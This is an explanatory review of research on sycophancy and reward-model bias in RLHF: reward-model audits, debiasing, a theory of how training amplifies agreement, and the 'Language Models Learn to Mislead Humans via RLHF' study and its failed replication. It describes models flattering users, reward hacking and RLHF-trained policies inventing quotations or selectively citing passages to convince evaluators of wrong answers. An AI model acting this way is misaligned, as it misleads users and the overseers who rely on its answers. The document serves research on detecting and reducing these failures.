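Reward models have improved since 2023, but they still give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five of them. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the reward model scored that answer highest.

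| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An unbiased reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa scored badly even when the suggestion was correct, so the extra sentence seems to have disturbed its scores in general. The best of the newer models still switched to the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it had got right when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion.

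An older problem is that reward models have often scored long answers highly whether or not they were useful. Fein and colleagues tested this with school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). DeBERTa barely distinguished correct from wrong answers at normal length but strongly favoured the padded ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

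All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, they favoured the confident one, although a hedge would have been useful to the reader. Results also differed by 2% to 28% depending on the order of the options. Scores rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

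Formatting can bias a reward model, as length can. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists five style biases, including length, measured in characters, and formatting, measured in paragraph breaks. A policy that learns to exploit such features could make every answer longer or split it into more paragraphs, whoever is asking.

Human raters may not have caused every bias these audits found, because labels from AI models can also favor agreement. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

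### Which corrections worked

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged h over answers with a given feature, such as hedging, and over matching answers without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, which roughly represents that feature. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

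h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction and α = 1 removes that part entirely.

The correction worked well for length. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to general requests, four of the five chose better answers than before, by a measure that controls for length. The correction also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of position in three. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

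Full correction was not always best. In a related test, the researchers checked whether reward models favoured high stated confidence only when an answer was correct. Full correction raised the correlation used to measure this from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose preference for confidence had been more informative to begin with.

With this treatment, the researchers could not make the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing other losses. The models' signal for agreement was apparently mixed with their signals for quality. This fits the preference data, in which raters liked to see users supported and many of those users were right.

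A correction that works on a reward model can also cause problems once a policy is trained against that model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and that reward models already favour confidence.

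Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, though the two biases can be linked. A separate dataset contains about 14,000 responses to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because that depends on which answers the starting model tends to write. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two starting models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. When they retested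 the length correction from *One Bias After Another*, it still improved results for four of the five reward models.

*From Constitutions to Control* reports some success in reducing sycophancy with a different kind of reward, which combines separate ratings for named behaviours. The researchers refitted the reward model so that undesirable behaviours could never raise the score. When they penalised sycophancy, the trained model's feedback on a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. The method requires developers to list the unwanted behaviour in advance and have a grader that can recognise it.

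## How a preference for agreement grows during training

The raters in Sharma and colleagues' study preferred agreement only mildly, but even a mild preference can change a model a great deal, because training keeps shifting probability towards whatever scores higher. Shapira and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically when this makes a model more sycophantic, and by how much.

### What training does with a fixed reward

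The analysis starts from the standard training objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty weighted by 1/β. For a single prompt, let base(y) be the probability that the starting model, or base policy, gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward of that response. The policy that maximises the objective is

π(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

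To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(π(y)/base(y)) + ln Z]. Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective for any policy q. The base policy cancels out, leaving

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ π).

The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and π are identical, so no other policy does as well as π. Real training only approximates this result, because one network has to serve every prompt and training stops after a limited number of steps.

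Now let g(y) measure some behaviour, for example by being 1 if the response agrees with a false claim in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the trained policy is the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives Theorem 1 of the analysis:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base policy's responses. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the responses the model already gives, it tends to go with a high value of e^(βr). For behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

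change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of the base policy's responses that show the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among responses with and without it.

In the loan example, seven raters in ten missed the error, so the wrong answer's reward was 0.85 higher than the correct one's. Suppose the base policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80%. Only the gap matters, so we can set the correct answer's reward to 0, which makes m₀ equal to 1. At β = 1, m₁ is e^0.85 = 2.34 and Z is 0.2 × 2.34 + 0.8 = 1.27. The wrong answer's share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.34 / 1.27 = 0.17, from 20% to 37%. At β = 3 its share is 76%, which exceeds the 70% of raters who chose it. As β grows further, the share approaches 100%, even though three raters in ten would still object to the answer.

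The preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.24. A gap of 0.24 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 20% to 24% at β = 1, and from 20% to 73% at β = 10.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base policy nearly always answers the same way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. But this protection weakens as β increases. If the base policy answers the loan question wrongly only 1% of the time, the trained policy does so 2% of the time at β = 1 and 11% at β = 3.

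Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. Then

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Since the wrong loan answer always outscores the correct one, the system returns the correct answer only if all N candidates are correct. It therefore returns the wrong answer 1 − 0.8^N of the time, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. The size of the score gap does not matter, because selection uses only the order of the scores. A gap of 0.01 would also give 97% at N = 16, whereas training on scores with that gap at β = 3 would barely change the policy's 20% rate of wrong answers.

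### Average rewards and rare extremes

When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in a yes/no behaviour is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it).

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if their average reward is lower. In the loan example at β = 0.1, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of 1.4 percentage points.

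Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest rewards, so the type of response with the higher average reward does not always become more common. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 5. The average reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.05 for corrections. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time at an optimisation strength of β = 0.5. This falls to 22% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 2, because the few corrections with a reward of 5 come to dominate. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can dominate on a prompt where corrections have the higher average reward.

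The result of a test at one level of optimisation may therefore not hold at another. The example is invented, but Shapira and colleagues plotted reward scores for three real prompts, and the scores were skewed to varying degrees, so the average alone didn't describe them well.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a gap in the rewards but can't create one. To trace the gap back to the ratings, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, which consist of one response that agrees with the user's false claim and one that corrects it. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in such a pair, then

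B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

with both responses drawn from the base policy. They call B the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two rewards, so B equals the mean reward gap. The loan example has only one mixed pair, and its B is the familiar 0.85.

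B measures a tendency to side with the user, whatever the user's side is. It can be positive both for a prompt that calls climate change a hoax and for one that exaggerates the science. Balancing the data between the two sides of a debate will therefore not remove this bias.

B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose that in 80% of mixed pairs, 65% of raters prefer the agreeing response, while in the other 20%, the agreeing response is so bad that only 2% prefer it. Raters then choose agreement 52% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 3.89 = −0.28, so weak optimisation would favour correction.

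The link between B and the reward gap also weakens when no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where raters prefer an agreeing answer to a first correction 98% of the time, the first correction to a second 94% of the time, and the second correction to the agreeing answer 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce them. With a fourth answer added, B is +0.32, but the best-fitting rewards give agreement a slightly lower average than correction, with a gap of −0.07.

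Such reversals are possible only if the reward model fits badly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choices on mixed pairs, and every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If these probabilities are all between 10% and 90% and B is 0.85, the mean gap must be positive as long as the average error is below about 7.6 percentage points.

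### Measuring the gap and testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used question-answering prompts from Sharma and colleagues, in which the user suggests an answer or asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guessed that it does. An agreeing response began "Yes, you're basically right", while a correcting one explained that muscle can't become fat.

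The reward models gave corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but scored agreeing responses higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and was similar for all three reward models regardless of size.

The percentages are only approximate because the researchers used system prompts to instruct the model either to support the user's stance and never correct it or to put factual accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of responses may also differ in assertiveness, warmth or length, which they did not control for, and all three are known to affect reward models' scores. The theorem also concerns what the base policy writes without such instructions, which the instructed responses may not resemble. The prompts are an imperfect measure of sycophancy too. In one of the published templates the user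 suggests the correct answer, and one of the sample prompts asks for the assistant's favourite colour. If the totals include such prompts, some of the agreement counted is harmless.

The researchers' second experiment partly addresses the concern about instructed responses. They divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, sampled ordinary answers from a separate Llama 3 model, and had the same reward model pick the best of N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as predicted. The sign of the gap measured on one model's instructed responses therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another model's ordinary answers. Since the same reward model both measured the gap and chose the answers, the experiment tests what happens after the reward is fixed. Nobody measured B in human ratings, and the link from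 raters to rewards has been shown only mathematically.

A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it was trained from. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers took both models from a public release and did not train the reinforcement learning version against the reward models they had measured.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how sycophancy grew during training, though with AI judges instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Claude wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The social-harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama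 model on each rubric.

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement between paired rubrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end of training, for all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often under the rubric that rewarded the value. The theory predicts this steady growth when training keeps optimizing a biased reward. The effect was small even though the team had selected the values to produce it, and with 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

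### Growth without raters who prefer agreement

A reward gap can arise without ratings of agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation. Yet only 4% of the preference data consisted of conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly.

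This came from how the developers made the data. In nearly half the response pairs, they labelled a large Qwen model's response as preferred and a much smaller Qwen model's as rejected, because they assumed that the larger model writes better answers. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 such pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

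These results fit the covariance theorem, because direct preference optimisation has an implicit reward, and here that reward favoured whatever the larger model was more likely to write. They are harder to explain if the bias starts with people who like agreement. B describes mixed pairs on one prompt at a time, but a model generalises from all its training data and can apparently acquire the bias from pairs that contain no agreement or disagreement.

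Yang and colleagues, who also tested OLMo 3 before and after this stage, found much smaller increases, of 2 to 4 percentage points on their three benchmarks. Their test with factual objections used increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave way in about 60% of cases before preference training, which left less room for an increase. Both teams found that the official version of Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after preference training when users objected to its answers. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the large and small Qwen models. The composition of the preference data seems to matter more than preference training itself.

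### Who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why human raters might prefer agreement. A rater may like an answer that supports the user's belief even if he doesn't share it. Or he may share the user's misconception and choose the answer he believes is true. They call the second explanation self-agreement. It should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so they conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic rewards and models than ratings by independent raters.

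To illustrate how large the difference could be with invented numbers, suppose people who hold a misconception prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and others prefer it 30% of the time. Authors who express the misconception all hold it, so their ratings give a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39. If 30% of independent raters hold it too, they choose agreement 45% of the time and the gap is −0.20, so training would favour the correction. If 70% of them hold it, they choose agreement 65% of the time and the gap is +0.62. Independent raters would therefore help much less with common misconceptions, which they often share with authors, than with uncommon ones.

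No experiment seems to have tested the conjecture directly. The nearest evidence comes from the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, whose raters only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This pattern would be expected if real askers become attached to their own views on important matters. However, the overall margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of authorship.

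Other studies support the explanation based on tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants rated answers to people describing a personal conflict, along with versions of those answers rewritten to be more receptive. They preferred the receptive versions even when they thought the person asking was in the wrong. If raters mainly reward a kind tone, changing the raters won't remove the preference, but a preference for kindness is less worrying than one for false claims.

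A direct test would have the people who wrote prompts with known errors and a group of independent raters rate the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. It would also need to record which independent raters share the error, to separate a preference for answers that match one's own beliefs from an author's pride in what they wrote. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings in roughly this way, from the people who took part in each conversation and from three outsiders. It studied similarity of style, so it shows that the design is practical but does not test the conjecture.

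### A penalty for agreement

For developers who can't remove the bias from the ratings, Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. They look for a policy that agrees with false claims no more often than the base policy did, and that otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy. Developers can obtain it by training on

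corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the response agrees with a false claim by the user and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}.

In the loan example, λ is 0.85 at every β because m₁/m₀ is e^(0.85β). The penalty cancels the gap, so the policy still gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, as it did before training. When ordinary training would already reduce agreement, λ is 0 and the penalty has no effect. Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ that keeps agreement steady on average.

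The penalty prevents sycophancy from growing but does not remove what was there at the start. That is a serious limit if most sycophancy is present before preference training begins, as Yang and colleagues found in small open models.

Penalising a model for agreeing with users who are wrong also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often imply an opinion without stating it, and a response can endorse that opinion through what it emphasises. The detector might be an AI judge or a small trained classifier, but either will make mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them. Because the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, developers also need a person or system that knows the correct answer.

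Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside a reward model, on about 400 examples to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. It was right on 94% of held-out examples. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much between answers as the reward did.

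One experiment applied Sharma and colleagues' feedback test to 300 poems. It measured sycophancy as how much more often comments became favourable when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. An open model called OpenChat wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and a reward model called UltraRM selected the best. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose under UltraRM's ordinary reward but fell when the reward included a penalty for sycophancy.

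In an earlier trial on 100 poems, best-of-N selection with a different reward model, Starling-RM, produced less sycophantic comments even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced sycophancy further. This may be because Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated preferences, though Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it was too small to learn the bias. The gap can therefore have either sign. But the chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on Starling-RM became slightly more sycophantic than its starting model, so best-of-N selection and training don't always affect sycophancy as similarly as the formulas suggest.

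The experiment shows that a penalty can change which answers a reward model selects, but Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy against the probe. Such a policy would have had more opportunity to find the probe's weaknesses. They warn that such probes can be brittle. One of their training sets paired strongly positive or negative comments on poems, labelled sycophantic, with neutral ones, so the probe may partly have learned to penalize strong opinions. That would reduce sycophancy on this test even if the probe could not distinguish deserved opinions from undeserved ones.

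## The reading-comprehension experiment and its failed replication

A reward model's bias towards agreement or confidence doesn't prove that the answers it selects mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such answers do, using human judges and an independent answer key. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and compared people's verdicts on the outputs before and after RLHF. They concluded that RLHF had made the models more convincing but not more often correct.

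The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. That December, three other researchers reported that the models in the reading task had been answering questions about stories that were mostly missing from their input.

### Three rewards and a name for the gap between them

Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reward". The oracle reward, R\*, is what the developers want, which in this task is a correct answer. Establishing it takes several expert judges with no time limit, so it is too expensive to use at scale. The human reward, R^human, is the verdict of one person with limited time, who may take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The training reward, R^train, is the proxy reward, an automatic imitation of that verdict.

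A policy can exploit any difference between R^train and R\*, which researchers call reward hacking. Many such exploits would not fool people. Wen and colleagues cite a model trained to write summaries that share many words with a reference summary. Its score rose, but its summaries were barely readable. Misleading people is harder, because the policy is trained on scores from the training reward, which imitates the evaluators, and never receives their actual verdicts. Whatever it learns from the imitation must also work on people, which might happen if the imitation has copied their weaknesses. Misleading people is also more harmful, because they can reject a bad answer only if they recognise it.

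The researchers call this behaviour U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". They contrast it with I-Sophistry, which experimenters produce on purpose through prompts, training examples or rewards. They classed the human part of Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions as I-Sophistry, because a prompt had told the model to deceive. They wrote that their own study examined sophistry that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", the phrase that much of the later dispute is about.

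If RLHF produces U-Sophistry, approval should rise by more than correctness and evaluators should accept more wrong answers, as Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument predicts.

### Thirty-five readers with three minutes each

The questions came from QuALITY, a public reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had determined which of four choices was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct choice and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it, so random guessing would be right half the time.

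The researchers started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained it to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 8,525 questions, using one of two reward models, both of them generic rater models. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering prompts of every kind. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues had collected those verdicts for a study of AI debate.

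For the human evaluation, the team hired 45 people through Upwork, a website for freelancers. After a trial round of ten arguments each, it dropped those who did very badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model. This should have made the group harder to fool. The 35 who stayed were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

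Evaluators saw the question, both choices, the whole passage, and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes most adults about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could search it for a quotation but not read it through. They stated their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the answer. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each incorrect one. None of them judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

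Each comparison covered 250 questions. The team drew 200 from questions that both models had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly, keeping right and wrong answers in balance. The other 50 were questions where only one model was right. The team then reweighted the results to match how often each case occurred. It calculated the false positive rate using only questions that both models got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty between the models can't explain a change in that rate.

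### More approval, more mistakes

Both reward models produced the predicted pattern. Correctness barely changed, while approval and the evaluators' mistakes both increased.

| Measure | General reward (Chatbot Arena) | Task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

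Before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged about two in five of the model's answers, only somewhat better than the half expected from random guessing. After RLHF on the task-specific reward, they did worse than random guessing.

The approval and error figures allow a rough estimate of how approval changed for right and wrong answers separately. If half the answers are right, both before and after training, the change in overall approval is the average of the changes for right and wrong answers. The change in the error rate is half the difference between them, since approving a wrong answer adds an error and approving a right one removes an error. Adding the changes in approval and error rate therefore gives the change in approval of wrong answers, and subtracting the error change from the approval change gives the change for right answers. For the general reward, this gives 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 points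 more approval of wrong answers and 2 points more of right ones. For the task-specific reward, it gives 21.6 points more for wrong answers and 9.6 points less for right ones, so the evaluators did not simply become more generous. After training with that reward, they approved wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 17 points.

Each false positive rate is based on only about 100 wrong answers, if the balanced sample split evenly. If each answer were judged once and independently, the margin of error on the difference between two rates would be about 13 percentage points either way. A rise of 24 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

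Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 76% of evaluators under the general reward and 71% under the task-specific one (p = 0.003 in each case), so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the averages. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models' answers, which suggests they didn't try less hard with the later model's. They also became more confident in their mistakes, and more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. The researchers warn against reading these confidence figures as true probabilities.

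In its most informative check, the team rewarded a model only for choosing the answer in the answer key. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the two reward models. Because nothing rewarded good arguments, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The researchers conclude that their reinforcement learning worked and that flaws in the training reward caused the sophistry. That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't explain where those flaws came from.

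### What made the wrong answers convincing

Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but they got better at it. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong choice with what looked like a quotation from the passage, including named economists and estimates that national economies would gain billions of dollars a year. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. On another question, about a character's disguise, the evaluator found that the evidence from the model before RLHF didn't support its choice, but thought the trained model's invented evidence stated the point directly.

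The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, the Belphins, who rule the Earth, turn out to be robots, but both models said they were an alien race. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's quotation had nothing to do with whether they were robots, but accepted the trained model's answer because it "provides the evidence needed". This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented quotation, because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it in the story.

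The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes argued for one choice and then supported the other, which readers could notice without opening the passage. After RLHF, it usually argued for only one side, and its errors about cause and effect went from obvious to subtle.

None of this requires knowledge of the particular reader, because statistics, quotations and a consistent argument persuade most people who have no time to check. The human results therefore look like strong evidence about generic rater models. The doubts are about how the policy learned these habits.

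### Stories that the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment by testing whether feedback from an AI would have the same effect. They ran the published code with the general reward model and reproduced the training result, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

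Then they noticed that a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had published already answered B to 88.5% of questions. A model that always answers B will be right about half the time, regardless of the stories' content.

A likely reason is that the code cut each passage after a fixed number of tokens, which Chandna and colleagues put at 482, less than a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but that maximum is 8.5 times the limit in the code. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to answer 86–89% of the questions. If 88% of questions are unanswerable and the policy guesses on those, even answering the rest correctly would give an accuracy of only 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%.

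That ceiling may be a little low. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously", but a partial clue can still make one of two choices more likely. The wording of the choices may also hint at the answer. Training on the answer key did raise correctness, so if those runs used the same shortened passages, there was something for the policy to learn, though it still had very little information.

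The reward models received only the question, the two choices, and the policy's answer and argument, without any part of the passage. This was true of both reward models when they scored the policy, and of the task-specific one when it learned from the earlier verdicts.

Suppose the starting model is right half the time, and 30% of its arguments are convincing, for right and wrong answers alike. Suppose also that the reward model can't check the answer and gives a convincing argument 1 point more than an unconvincing one. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an optimisation strength of β = 2 raises the share of convincing arguments from 30% to 76% but leaves accuracy at 50%. Anyone who judges by the argument will then accept many more wrong answers. If the reward model could also check the passage and gave correct answers an extra point, accuracy would rise to 88%.

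A reward model that can't see the passage can still push a policy towards the truth if right answers tend to come with better arguments. But the policy has to read enough of the story to argue better for the right answer, and in this experiment it usually couldn't. The two omissions therefore made each other worse, because the policy had little chance of being right and was rewarded for being right only when that improved its argument.

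Readers of the original paper would have had trouble discovering this. An appendix table of the inputs at each stage of training lists no passage for the reward models, which matches the code. But it also lists none for the policy, which did receive the opening of each story. The paper does not mention that the stories were cut.

### The experiment with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. Llama 2 can't process passages that long, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and then justified its choice. They rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those in Khan and colleagues' debate study.

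In the new run, proxy reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy rose from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it, whereas in the original it went from roughly 52% to 50%. The new policy also stopped favouring one letter. The training log starts at a lower accuracy, 36%. A score below 50% on a two-way choice suggests that some answers were missing or unreadable, so part of the gain in the log probably comes from learning the required format.

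Because so much had changed, the researchers did one more run. They cut the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the new language model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But they report that they found no reward hacking in this run either.

This result suggests that missing passages were not enough to produce the original finding, and that it also depended on Llama 2 or the old prompts. Chandna and colleagues did not separate the effects of the model and the prompts, but argue that the original finding would be fragile in either case. That is fair, but their summary blames the reward hacking "entirely" on the missing text, which their last run contradicts.

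Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the claim they are testing. They look for a rising proxy reward and falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rises while correctness stays about the same, and accuracy in their own experiment fell by just two points or so. A policy stuck near chance might still be learning to write more convincing arguments. If the proxy reward rose in the last run, the effect Wen and colleagues described could still be present, and only human evaluators could tell.

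One of the changes addresses invented evidence. The new prompts tell the policy that a fact-checker will mark whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they tell the reward model not to trust quotations that don't match. Khan and colleagues had given their human judges a similar tool. The marks give the reward model a little information about the story even when it can't see the story. If the marking stayed in place for the last run, it could explain why fabrication no longer helped the policy, though it would not stop a policy from choosing genuine quotations selectively, as with the Belphins.

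The labels for the changes are inconsistent. Access to the full story is first in the list of changes but is labeled change 2 in a later heading, and a caption describes the last run as "changes 1 + 3". The text makes clear that the researchers removed access to the story.

The reanalysis covers only one of the three settings in the original study. The researchers did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason it would avoid the same problems, and for the programming task they mainly inspected the code and data. They tried few combinations because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. Above all, nobody has shown the new models' answers to people. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and these might be more convincing than before, less convincing or about the same.

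### The reply, and what counts as unintended

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen's team with the December 2025 version of their analysis. On the shortened passages, the team said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, though the largest laboratories may be able to.

The reply said that the passage was deliberately withheld from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. Khan and colleagues' judges had not read the stories either.

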